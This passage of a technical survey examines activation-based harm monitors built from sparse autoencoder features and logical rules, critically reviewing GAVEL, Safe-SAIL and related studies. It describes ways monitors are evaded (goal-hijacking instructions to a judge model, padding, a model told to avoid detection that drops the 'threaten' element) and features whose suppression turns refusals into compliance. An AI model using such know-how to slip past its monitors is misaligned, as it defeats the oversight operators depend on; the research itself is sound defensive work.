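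The method needs few examples. It kept about 99% of its performance, averaged over 13 languages, with 10% of the data for choosing features, which would be roughly 200 toxic and 200 clean texts per language. This may be enough because, by a rough calculation with 200 texts in each group, the highest Δ among 65,000 unrelated features would be only about 0.2 by chance, so a feature with a true gap of 0.57 would still stand out.

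### Mutual information with a label

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, rank features by mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the label y by knowing the feature's strength s:

MI(s, y) = Σ_s Σ_y p(s, y) log [ p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y)) ]

The result is zero if the two are unrelated. Because it is never negative, they multiply it by −1 if the feature is weaker on average in harmful cases.

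Ranking features by mutual information can give a different order from Qwen-Scope's. Treating the three features in the table as either on or off gives scores of 0.30 bits for A, 0.02 for B and 0.05 for C. B and C have the same Δ, but C scores more than twice as high because it never fires on clean text. Mutual information is therefore probably the better choice for narrow and rare kinds of harm, where a detector must raise few false alarms.

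Upadhyaya and Sikdar labelled examples by whether the model's *response* was harmful, but read the features at the last token of the prompt. A high-scoring feature might therefore depend more on whether the model is about to comply than on what the user asked for. For English prompts, the harm signal was strongest at layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 40 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-IT.

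*SAFER* (2025) applies a related method to reward models, which score answers during a language model's training. It selects the features whose strength differs most between preferred and rejected answers, then keeps only those that GPT-4o gives the highest rating for relevance to safety.

### Fine-grained safety features in Safe-SAIL

Toxic and clean texts differ in much more than toxicity, including topic and style. Weng, Zheng and colleagues tried to remove these differences by having a language model rewrite each risky query to omit the risky concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. They made 10,000 pairs of original and rewritten queries on pornography, politics, violence and terror. For each concept, they kept the features whose firing identified the originals with high enough precision and recall.

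After labelling, this gave 1,758 safety-related features from five layers, 309 of them on pornography. Some are quite specific. When the researchers asked the model about 20 pornographic websites, one feature responded to explicit meaning in the address and two others to the form of the address. All three barely fired for onlyfans.com, although the model confidently classed it as adult content. Either other features represent that knowledge or the model makes the connection in some weaker way.

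The pairs can also be used to choose how sparse an SAE should be. The researchers trained SAEs with 20,480 features on the MLP output of layer 17, varying only k. For each SAE, they counted the features that, in more than a quarter of pairs, fired on the original but not on its rewrite. This count requires no labelling and ranked the SAEs almost exactly as the full procedure did.

| k | Reconstruction error | Features that separate over a quarter of pairs | Safety features found |
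|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The SAE that reconstructed activations most accurately had no usable safety features. Weng, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the small share of the model's concepts that concern safety. They argue that as more features fire at once, fewer of the SAE's features represent rare subjects. An SAE on the residual stream with k = 200 had 505 safety features, fewer than half as many as the one on the MLP output. These SAEs were trained on texts about the four risky subjects, so a general-purpose SAE of the same size would probably contain fewer safety features.

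### Features that other features suppress

All of these methods look for features that activate on harmful text. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, argue that an inactive feature can matter too. A feature that helps the model refuse may be inactive because the prompt is unrelated to it or because other active features are suppressing it, and its activation strength looks the same in both cases.

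Swain and Dutta use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. For each feature f, they calculate a counterfactual activation potential (CAP):

CAP(f) = z_α(f) × z_γ(f) × SC(f)

Here α measures how closely the residual stream aligns with the encoder weights of feature f, and so how strongly the prompt drives f to activate. The suppression γ sums the strengths of the active features that suppress f, each weighted by its connection to f. Both are averaged over harmful prompts that the model refused, and z expresses each average as the number of standard deviations above or below the mean for all the features studied. Safety criticality (SC) is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when f is switched off.

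A feature can get a high CAP when both its z-scores are negative, because their product is positive, although the score is meant to be high only when all three parts are. With an SC of 0.5, a feature with z-scores of 1.5 and 2 gets a CAP of 1.5, and so does one with z-scores of −1.5 and −2, which has little drive and little suppression.

Switching off every feature one at a time would take far too long, so a filter first picks 50 candidates per model. It keeps features that fire more often and more strongly on refused harmful prompts than on benign ones, then ranks them by how consistent the difference is. The method can therefore find a feature that is only sometimes suppressed, but it would miss one that never fires.

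Swain and Dutta tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of candidate features turned at least one refusal into compliance when switched off individually. When an attack reworded a refused request until the model complied, suppression of the highest-scoring features generally rose and their activation fell. Strengthening the suppression directly also produced more compliance than strengthening random features. Undoing the suppression rarely brought the refusal back, so refusal seems to depend on several features at once.

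They also trained classifiers to separate refused harmful prompts from benign ones, with these AUROCs:

| Input | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.546 | 0.453 |
| Strengths of all active features | 0.668 | 0.421 |
| CAP terms of the 50 candidates | 0.788 | 0.719 |

CAP did better than the two methods it was compared with, but both of those did worse than guessing on Qwen3-8B. Llorente-Saguer's simple directions, by contrast, separated harmful from harmless prompts well. The dataset in the CAP comparison may partly explain the difference, since it includes harmless prompts written to look like attacks. The evidence that suppression occurs is stronger than the evidence that CAP is a good detector.

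### Search by agents

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use AI agents to search for features. A user types a request such as "find safety-relevant features". One agent gathers prompts in labelled groups, tests whether each feature's strength differs between groups and discards negligible differences. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. The idea is similar to Qwen-Scope's, but the statistics are more elaborate.

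The second agent tests a label by writing 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model and revises the label where the predictions are wrong. One feature in a Gemma 2 model was originally labelled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the tests showed that it responds to informal French in texts on those subjects. If two quite different labels pass the tests, the agent reports that the feature has no single meaning.

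A revised label beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, each original competed with up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than the 20% expected in that case. The French example shows that revision can correct a bad label, but the win rates don't show that revision usually improves labels.

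Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also had the system look for a feature related to explosives. Weakening the direction it found made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but the model still refused an unrelated request. This suggests that the feature contributed to the first refusal, although the evidence is a single demonstration.

### Splitting and absorption

As an SAE grows, a broad feature tends to split into narrower ones, so "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a small l. Such splits do little harm if one finds all the resulting features and uses them together. Kim and colleagues describe a worse kind, in which two features divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary and each looks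 sensible on its own.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that appeared to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short". The SAE had another feature for "short", and its direction already included some of the "starts with S" direction. Firing that feature alone incurred a smaller sparsity penalty than firing both, just as "tax scam" incurred a smaller penalty than "taxation" plus "threat" in the example above.

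Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data made from four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE's feature for the broader concept did not fire whenever the narrower one was present. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

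In a monitor, a feature labelled "threat" may therefore miss the kinds of threat that have their own features. Choosing features by Δ helps somewhat, because a common absorbing feature will also fire more on toxic texts and be selected, but a rare one may not fire on any text in the sample.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different start can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to its match was at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder weights. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M, a small model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B with SAEs of 131,000 features.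 TopK SAEs varied more between runs than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one run.

Some features from one run had no close match in the other but were still easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

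Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report partly reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, though most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the unstable ones more often responded to word fragments, capitals or punctuation. Unstable features still tended to occupy the same region of activation space in each run, as if each SAE had divided that region differently. The researchers also built new SAEs by pooling features from several runs and keeping the most stable. These SAEs were more consistent and rebuilt activations nearly as well.

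GPT-2 is small and old, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs in a larger model. Unstable features also fire less than half as often as stable ones, which is worrying for harm detection because many harms are rare. But an operator who keeps using one SAE doesn't need another run to find the same features. The differences matter more for anyone who retrains the SAE or wants to draw conclusions about what the model itself represents.

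### Labels that mislead

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested automatically labelled features on transcripts of a game in which models lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the deceptive examples. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The others may respond to writing *about* deception rather than to a model deceiving someone, a difference that a label based on typical texts would easily fail to capture.

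Labels can also be too broad. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) questions whether automatic labels follow human concepts as closely as their scores suggest. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that even an accurate label may not identify a feature, because many other features can fit the same description.

The most serious objection is that high scores may not depend on what an SAE learned. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) reports that Korznikov and colleagues found that features with random components could do about as well as features from fully trained SAEs on standard tests, including tests of interpretability. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on a language model with random weights still received plausible labels. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that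 training discovered anything. A study that claims training did discover something should show that random features do worse under the same procedure.

Kim and colleagues want people to help evaluate feature labels again, since language models both write the labels and grade them. Their system collects labels from three models and scores from three measures, and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Experts judge a small number of features, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest (16,384 in the published case). The experts also record whether a failure comes from the label, which may miss a shared context or spelling pattern, or from the feature, which may have no coherent pattern. Models can agree because they share a bias, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so the experts' reading of the texts remains the most important check.

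A wrong feature label can't lower the F1 of Qwen-Scope's detector, because the detector chooses features by how they behave on toxic and clean texts. The label can still mislead a moderator who wants to know why the detector flagged a text, and explaining such decisions is one of the main reasons for using named factors.

A feature that accompanies harm also need not cause it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that scores based on how a feature varies with a behaviour do not in general predict the effect of changing the feature. In experiments on four combinations of model and SAE, they switched off single features and checked whether the model's output moved in the predicted direction. Where switching off a feature had any effect, predictions from the model's gradients were right in 91% to 97% of cases, and predictions from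 a linear probe in 17% to 35%. The tasks did not concern harm. A correlation may be enough for a monitor, which only has to detect harmful behaviour, but anyone who wants to suppress the behaviour by removing a feature should test the removal directly.

### Concepts that never appear

SAE training does not ensure that a wanted concept gets its own feature. Training favours features that help reconstruct many activations, and a concept such as "asking for payment details" may be too rare or too easy to assemble from other features. In Safe-SAIL, the number of safety features fell from 1,160 to none as k rose, and Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that a feature found in one training run could be absent from the next.

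An operator can improve the chance of finding a feature for a concept by training the SAE on texts from the relevant domain, as Safe-SAIL did, or by searching several SAEs. Pairs of texts with and without the concept make it fairly easy to test whether any feature separates them. If none does, a practical alternative is to define the factor in advance and train a detector for it, as GAVEL does.

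## Combining factors into rules

For a 2,000-token conversation, GAVEL's detector produces 46,000 probabilities, one for each of the 23 elements at every token. A rule reduces them to a single decision about whether to raise an alarm.

### Thresholds, windows and the presence vector

After comparing each token's probabilities with the elements' thresholds, the system looks back over a window, the stretch of conversation within which elements count as occurring together. At token t, a window of N tokens is

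W_t = {max(1, t − N + 1), …, t}

The presence vector s_t has one entry per element. The entry s_t[c] is 1 if element c crossed its threshold at any token in the window, and 0 otherwise. Rozenfeld and colleagues usually let the window cover the whole conversation.

Suppose a model is making a scam call, and the highest probabilities in each part of the call are as follows (the numbers are invented):

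| Part of the call | "Taxation" | "Threaten" | Presence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller claims to be from the tax office | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1, 0 |
| The caller asks for the victim's name | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1, 0 |
| The caller demands payment and mentions arrest | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1, 1 |

With both thresholds at 0.5, a rule that requires both elements fires in the third part. If the window covered only the latest part, the rule would never fire, because "taxation" would have left the window before the threat appeared.

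Errors accumulate over a long window. When the window covers the whole conversation, an entry that has switched to 1 never switches back, so one wrong token marks the element as present for the rest of the conversation. A detector that wrongly reports an element on one token in 10,000 would do so at least once in about 18% of 2,000-token conversations, if its errors were independent. A rule requiring two such elements would then fire wrongly in about 3% of conversations. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since a discussion of tax penalties could set off both detectors, so requiring a second element may reduce false alarms by less than this.

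### Nine rules

A rule pairs a predicate, which is a formula over the presence vector, with a response. The formula can use "and", "or" and "not". These are GAVEL's nine predicates in words, where "any directive" means any of the seven directives to the user, such as "buy" or "send or transfer":

| Misuse | Predicate |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information) |
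| Tax authority scam | threaten AND taxation |
| Romance scam | engage emotionally AND (build trust OR masquerade as human) AND (payment tools OR any directive) |
| E-commerce scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any directive |
| SQL injection | craft SQL queries AND incorrect SQL syntax |
| Reinforcing delusions | conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR masquerade as human OR sycophantic) |
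| Election content | create content AND electoral politics |
| Racism | create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR spread hate speech) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR spread hate speech) |

The phishing rule is meant to detect a model writing text, such as an email, with a request for the reader to click a link or hand over information. Its last alternative is very broad and, taken literally, also covers a model helping a company write a privacy notice.

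The paper also gives this rule in a more readable syntax, but that version has "grant" where the formula has "provide or give". An operator who copied it would be looking for requests for permissions instead of requests for information. This is probably a slip, but it matters because written rules are supposed to be easy to share and audit.

The tax rule is the simplest and has the opposite problem. It requires a threat, so even with a perfect detector it would miss a scammer who promises a refund in exchange for bank details.

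The last condition of the romance rule accepts any of eight alternatives, because scammers can ask for many things, but each alternative adds another chance of a false match. If each appeared wrongly in 3% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about 22% of them. The rule therefore relies on its other two conditions to keep false alarms down.

None of the nine rules uses "not", which is awkward to combine with a growing window. For example, the rule "threaten AND taxation AND NOT fiction", meant to exempt fiction, could fire on the first page of a crime story, before the detector had found any sign that the text was fiction.

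When a rule fires, the system can stop the model, replace its output with a scripted reply or alter its activations to change its behaviour. In conference slides, Rozenfeld and colleagues show some example rules that trigger a milder response, an alert. The experiments tested only detection, and they measured whether a rule fired in a conversation but not how early. Timing matters because an alarm is much less useful after the victim has paid.

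### Giving a rule a score

A yes-or-no rule leaves an operator no simple way to trade missed harm against false alarms. Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore define a score for rules that join elements with "and". It is the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities:

S = (P(c₁) × P(c₂) × … × P(c_k))^(1/k)

The paper does not specify how to get one probability per element from a whole conversation, but taking the highest so far is a natural choice. In the invented scam call, the tax rule starts with 0.9 for "taxation" and 0.02 for "threaten", so its score is √(0.9 × 0.02) = 0.13. The threat raises "threaten" to 0.8 and the score to √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.85. An ordinary average would have given 0.46 before any threat, which is far too high for a rule that requires a threat.

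Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that the score drops sharply whenever a required element is missing, but the drop is smaller in longer rules. With two elements at 0.9 and a third at 0.02, the score is 0.25, and with four at 0.9 and a fifth at 0.02, it is 0.42. Each rule would therefore need its own cut-off.

Only three of the nine rules (tax, SQL injection and elections) consist purely of "and". The paper shows curves based on these scores for the full set of rules but does not explain how "or" is scored, so anyone reproducing the curves has to guess. The choice can change a score substantially. Suppose a conversation has 0.9 for "create content", 0.3 for "click or enter", 0.7 for "provide or give" and 0.2 for "personal information". If the bracket in the phishing rule takes its highest value, the score is √(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.79. Treating all four elements as required would give 0.44, which is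 less sensible because it would give a phishing email a lower score for using only one trick.

### Results on the nine misuses

Rozenfeld and colleagues monitored Mistral-7B for nine misuses. For each misuse, they used 50 of 150 harmful conversations for calibration and tested on the other 100, plus 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The harmless set for racism, for instance, contains questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. Each conversation has 7 to 18 exchanges. The table gives averages over the nine misuses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless items that a detector does not flag.

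| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Activation classifier, one class per misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 (text classifier) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| RepBending | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| CAST | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Google Perspective | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
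| JBShield | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

GAVEL has the best averages, but most of the other methods were built for different tasks. RepBending and Circuit Breakers change how a model behaves and are not detectors. JBShield detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Perspective rates the toxicity of text, which is a poor signal for scams because scammers tend to be polite. Its AUROC on romance scams was 0.00, so it nearly always rated the scams as less toxic than the harmless conversations. CAST normally uses its score to decide when to steer a model. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on e-commerce scams but flagged 96% of the harmless conversations, which suggests a badly placed threshold more than an uninformative score.

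The AUROC column also mixes methods that output graded scores with methods that output yes-or-no decisions. For RepBending, Circuit Breakers and the OpenAI service, AUROC and balanced accuracy are almost identical in every category, which is what happens when AUROC is calculated from yes-or-no decisions. This usually gives a lower AUROC than graded scores would.

Llama Guard's published AUROC of 0.62 on reinforcing delusions is inconsistent with its other published results. Its balanced accuracy and false positive rate imply that it flagged 73% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. Every flagged conversation should score above every unflagged one, so the AUROC should be at least 0.73 × 0.99 = 0.72. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the scores and the decisions came from different outputs. Balanced accuracy is probably the safer comparison, and on that measure GAVEL leads Llama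 Guard by only 0.96 to 0.93.

The activation classifier is the most relevant comparison, because it reads the same kind of activations but learns each misuse as a whole. According to the paper's summary of the baselines, it trained on 9,000 malicious dialogues and no harmless ones. GAVEL's detector also trained without harmless conversations, but a category classifier would normally include some, and harmless examples that resemble the misuse might well have removed many of the activation classifier's false alarms.

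The two systems differ in both their training texts and their use of rules, so it is unclear which difference helps. Training a small classifier on GAVEL's 23 element scores and comparing it with the handwritten rules could settle this. If the classifier did equally well, the benefit would come from the elements, and the rules would mainly make the system easier to adjust.

The test also favours GAVEL because the same team chose the nine misuses, wrote the rules for them and had GPT-4.1 generate the conversations. A tax scam in this dataset, for example, is likely to contain threats because that is how the team thinks of tax scams. The results therefore show that the rules work on the scams the team had in mind, but they are much weaker evidence about scams that a criminal might devise after reading the rules.

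### False alarms that vary between tables

Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested GAVEL on 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a collection of instructional chats, and DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations and 0.8% of the DialogSum ones, while the activation classifier flagged 3% and 0%. GAVEL raised fewer false alarms than the classifier on harmless conversations that resembled misuse, but more on ordinary ones, which make up most of a real service's traffic.

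If one conversation in 1,000 were a violation, and a detector caught 94% of violations but also flagged 8.8% of other conversations, about one in 100 of its alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate may be high because "create content" appears in four rules and people often ask assistants to write things. A harmless essay about an election, for example, fits the election rule. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't break down the false alarms by rule.

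The figures for the nine misuses are not stable either. Three parts of the paper report results for Mistral-7B with what appears to be the same method and the same categories (all figures are percentages, and the true positive rates in the first column follow from the published balanced accuracy):

| Measure | Main results | Comparison with GPT-4 | Attention and MLP ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism, false positives | 0 | 2 | 9 |
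| E-commerce scam, false positives | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Tax scam, true positives | 86 | 86 | 94 |
| SQL injection, true positives | 88 | 89 | 94 |
| Romance scam, true positives | 100 | 100 | 96 |

The paper gives no reason for the differences. Lower thresholds in the ablation could explain why it caught more tax scams and raised more false alarms elsewhere, but not why it caught fewer romance scams, unless only some thresholds were lower. Most likely, the ablation used a separately trained detector with its own thresholds. The ablation's description also lists layers 13 to 27, while the main system uses 13 to 26, although these may be the same range written differently.

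If so, retraining the detector can move the false positive rate for one misuse from 0% to 14%. The average rate across the nine misuses is about 0.4% in the main results and 2.7% in the ablation. Both are below the activation classifier's 7%, so the main conclusion about closely related conversations still holds. However, an operator probably couldn't rely on the near-zero headline rate.

### GPT-4 as a judge

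A cheaper alternative to all this machinery is to describe the nine misuses to a language model and ask it to read the conversation. Rozenfeld and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, both with and without the definitions behind GAVEL's rules. They then repeated the test with three kinds of attack. "Misdirection" pads the harmful text with unrelated chatter, "goal hijacking" inserts instructions telling the judge to ignore its task, and "evasion" tells the model producing the harm to avoid detection. These are averages over the nine misuses, in percent:

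| Test | GAVEL | GPT-4 with definitions | GPT-4 without definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, true positives | 94 | 94 | 92 |
| No attack, false positives | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| Misdirection, true positives | 94 | 23 | – |
| Goal hijacking, true positives | 94 | 56 | – |
| Evasion, true positives | 95 | 84 | 79 |

Without an attack, GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL, and without the definitions it raised fewer false alarms. Most of the false alarms that came with the definitions were on election content, where the rate rose from 0% to 30%. A reader who took "create content AND electoral politics" at face value would be expected to do roughly the same. GAVEL flagged only 1% of the same harmless conversations, so its detector must respond to something narrower than the names of the two elements suggest. This makes the rule work better here, but it undermines the idea that one can tell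 what a rule will catch by reading it.

GAVEL has a large advantage under misdirection and goal hijacking because padding cannot remove an element from a presence vector that covers the whole conversation, and the detector has no instructions to override. But the table of attack results has no false positive rates, and padding gives a whole-conversation window more chances to raise false alarms. GPT-4, the judge used for comparison, is also an old model. A newer judge that read the conversation in short pieces would probably be much harder to distract.

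Evasion is the most informative attack because it changes the harmful text itself. GAVEL held up well on average, but its detection of tax scams fell from 86% to 71%, while GPT-4 with definitions caught 91%. A model trying to be subtle may well stop making open threats, but the tax rule requires the element "threaten". Rozenfeld and colleagues expect that avoiding an element will usually spoil the attack, but it seems that a model can sometimes run this scam without that element.

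GAVEL did better at detecting covert marketing of a medical service. Its five-element rule caught 73% of 250 such conversations, while GPT-4 caught 24%. The rule flagged one of 100 harmless conversations, and GPT-4 flagged none. The text of covert marketing conversations looks like ordinary advice, so reading activations should help most in cases like this.

### Counting sparse autoencoder features

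Rules can also combine features from a sparse autoencoder. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, define φ_r as 1 when feature r exceeds its threshold, and write a rule as an "or" of "ands":

φ = (φ₁ AND φ₂) OR (φ₃ AND φ₄ AND φ₅) OR …

Any rule without "not" can be written in this form. GAVEL's phishing rule becomes three pairs, each combining "create content" with one of the alternatives, and its romance rule becomes 16 triples.

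Aswal and Hudelot got their features by training an SAE on 1,500 harmful prompts, using attention activations from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. Of the SAE's 8,192 features, 473 had a non-negligible average activation. The researchers discarded 339 of these as "junk" because they responded to things like punctuation and stock phrases, and kept the other 134 as "rich". However, 131 of the 134 responded strongly to prompts in the category of illegal and dangerous activities, and all of them responded to several categories. Features this unspecific gave little basis for writing a rule such as "threat AND taxation".

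The experiments therefore tested simpler rules, most of which count how many features fire. Rules for particular kinds of harm were left to future work. The test set had 250 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset covering 14 kinds of harm, and 250 harmless queries written by GPT-4.1.

| Rule or comparison | True positives (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 features fire | 0.0 | 0.0 |
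| Any feature fires | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| At least 8 features fire in the prompt | 82.8 | 41.2 |
| At least 8 features fire on the same token | 78.8 | 21.6 |
| At least 10 firings in total | 70.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| The model's own refusals | 21.6 | 1.6 |

Aswal and Hudelot call the false positive rates of their better rules competitively low, but blocking a fifth of harmless queries would make most services unusable. The true rates may be worse, because the researchers searched for the best settings and the paper doesn't mention using separate data for this search. The published formulas for the third and fifth rules are also identical, although the descriptions suggest that the third should count each feature only once.

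The best rule requires eight features to be active on a single token. Several risk-related features responding to the same word are apparently better evidence than the same features scattered over a prompt, which favours short windows. However, the SAE was weak because it was trained for only 300 steps, on harmful prompts alone, and at a layer where activations still mostly reflect individual words. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well rules would work with better features.

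### Chains of inference

A rule in GAVEL only raises an alarm, whereas *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) lets the conclusion of one rule become a condition in the next.

Their system first builds a dictionary of concepts from SAE features, using labelled examples. A concept can be a single feature, a weighted sum of several, or a shallow decision tree that checks features one after another. Each concept gets the threshold with the best balanced accuracy on the examples. The system then scores concepts for each token and for the whole text. If a(c, t) is concept c's score at token t and τ its threshold, the two values are

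A_local[c, t] = max(a(c, t) − τ, 0)

A_global[c] = max(mean over t of a(c, t) − τ, 0)

The local value suits concepts tied to particular words, while the global value suits concepts such as sarcasm that no single word reveals. One stray token can switch on a concept in GAVEL's presence vector but not in an average over the text, though averaging could also hide a single threat in a long conversation.

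In the last stage, forward chaining, the system applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the list of facts and repeats until nothing new follows. One of the tests, PrOntoQA, uses invented words. In one example, Alex is a lempus, lempuses are vumpuses, vumpuses are shumpuses, shumpuses are impuses, impuses are zumpuses, and zumpuses are not fast. The system concludes in five steps that Alex is not fast. It then pushes the model's activations towards the derived answer.

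Llama-3.1-8B alone got about 50% of these true-or-false questions right, no better than guessing. With the inference system it got about 95%, whether the question needed one, three or five steps. GPT-4o fell from 97% with one step to 66% with five. But Helff and colleagues gave the other models the facts as text, and their own system the same facts as ready-made logical rules. A logic engine does not get worse as the number of steps grows, so the result mainly shows that the system can detect the right concepts and steer the model to the answer.

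A test with indirect descriptions is more relevant to disguised harm. The models had to match the colours of a train's cars to a flag. The colours were either named or described by comparison, such as "like a tomato" for red. With the inference system, Gemma-2-9B scored 94% on named colours and 86% on described ones, compared with 35% and 26% without it. The system had learned its concepts only from named colours, which suggests that combining several features can recover a concept the text never names, at least when the concept is as simple as a colour.

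The safety test used BeaverTails, with about 3,700 training and 3,000 test examples. Its rules were trivial: each of the 14 categories implied "unsafe", as in "terrorism → unsafe". Average balanced accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B depended on how the system represented a category:

| Representation of each category | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Most active SAE feature (baseline) | 57.9 |
| One feature, chosen and thresholded with labels | 73.4 |
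| Weighted sum of several features | 79.2 |
| Decision tree over features | 83.0 |

The last three rows use the same rules, so the improvement among them comes from using more features and combining them better, not from logical inference. A decision tree is itself a set of "and" and "or" conditions, but these are learned from data. The best results therefore came from learned rules over features, with a handwritten rule on top that had almost no effect. An accuracy of 83% is still not very high, since a detector that was equally accurate on harmful and harmless texts would flag 17% of the harmless ones. The decision trees did worst on misinformation (62%) and non-violent unethical behaviour (65%), which Helff and colleagues attribute to the lack of SAE features that match these categories.

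### Order, speaker and context

A presence vector records which elements occurred but not when. A romance scammer builds trust and then asks for money, but a chat that starts with a purchase and ends warmly also satisfies GAVEL's rule. A shorter window would require the elements to be close together, but it would miss scams that develop slowly. It would be better to store the first token at which each element appeared, so that a rule could require "build trust" to come before "payment tools". Rozenfeld and colleagues leave rules that track such sequences to future work.

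The vector doesn't record who is speaking either. Someone might paste in a threatening letter from a supposed tax officer and ask whether it is genuine. If the model quotes the letter in its reply, "taxation" and "threaten" may both become active, even though the model is helping a victim. Whether the rule wrongly flags the reply then depends on whether the detector has learned the difference between making a threat and discussing one. Keeping separate presence vectors for the user and the model would help when only the user's message contains the threat, but not when the model repeats it.

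A rule also cannot specify how its elements relate to each other. "Threaten AND taxation" does not require the threat to be about tax, so a thriller with a murder threat in one chapter and an accountant in another would satisfy it. Requiring both elements on the same token would exclude many such cases but would also miss the invented scam call, where the caller mentions the tax office first and threatens arrest later.

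Some distinctions are not in the conversation. The e-commerce rule requires only a request for personal information, a discussion of payment and an instruction to click or enter something, and a genuine online shop's conversations with customers include all three. The operator may know whether the shop is real, but the activations may not show it. An operator that runs a shop's own assistant would have to switch this rule off or add a condition based on who is using the model.

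## Accuracy and cost compared with plain probes and text classifiers

A plain probe needs one set of labelled examples and learns one direction. Splitting activations into factors takes more work, so it should have some benefit, such as better accuracy or decisions that are easier to explain. GAVEL's comparison with a plain activation classifier does not show how much of its advantage came from using factors. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train the same kind of classifier on the same examples with either raw activations or SAE features.

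### A favourable result for SAE features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, ran such a test on jailbreak detection, screening for harmful prompts and toxicity detection. They used three Gemma 2 models and ready-made SAEs with about 16,000 to 131,000 features. They added up each feature's strengths over the whole text, binarised the totals (1 if above 1, otherwise 0), and trained a logistic regression on the result.

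Suppose a "threat" feature has strengths of 0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on the four tokens of a short text. Its total is 1.5, which becomes 1. Another feature, with a strength of 0.2 on every token, has a total of 0.8, which becomes 0. In a ten-token text, that feature's total would be 2.0, which becomes 1. Long texts therefore switch on more features, so the classifier may partly be measuring length.

The SAE classifiers reached a macro F1 above 0.8, and those for the two larger models averaged above 0.85. Features from middle layers did slightly better than those from early or late ones. Gallifant and colleagues also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token before adding them up. This sometimes gave slightly better results, but binarising the full set did about as well without the selection step.

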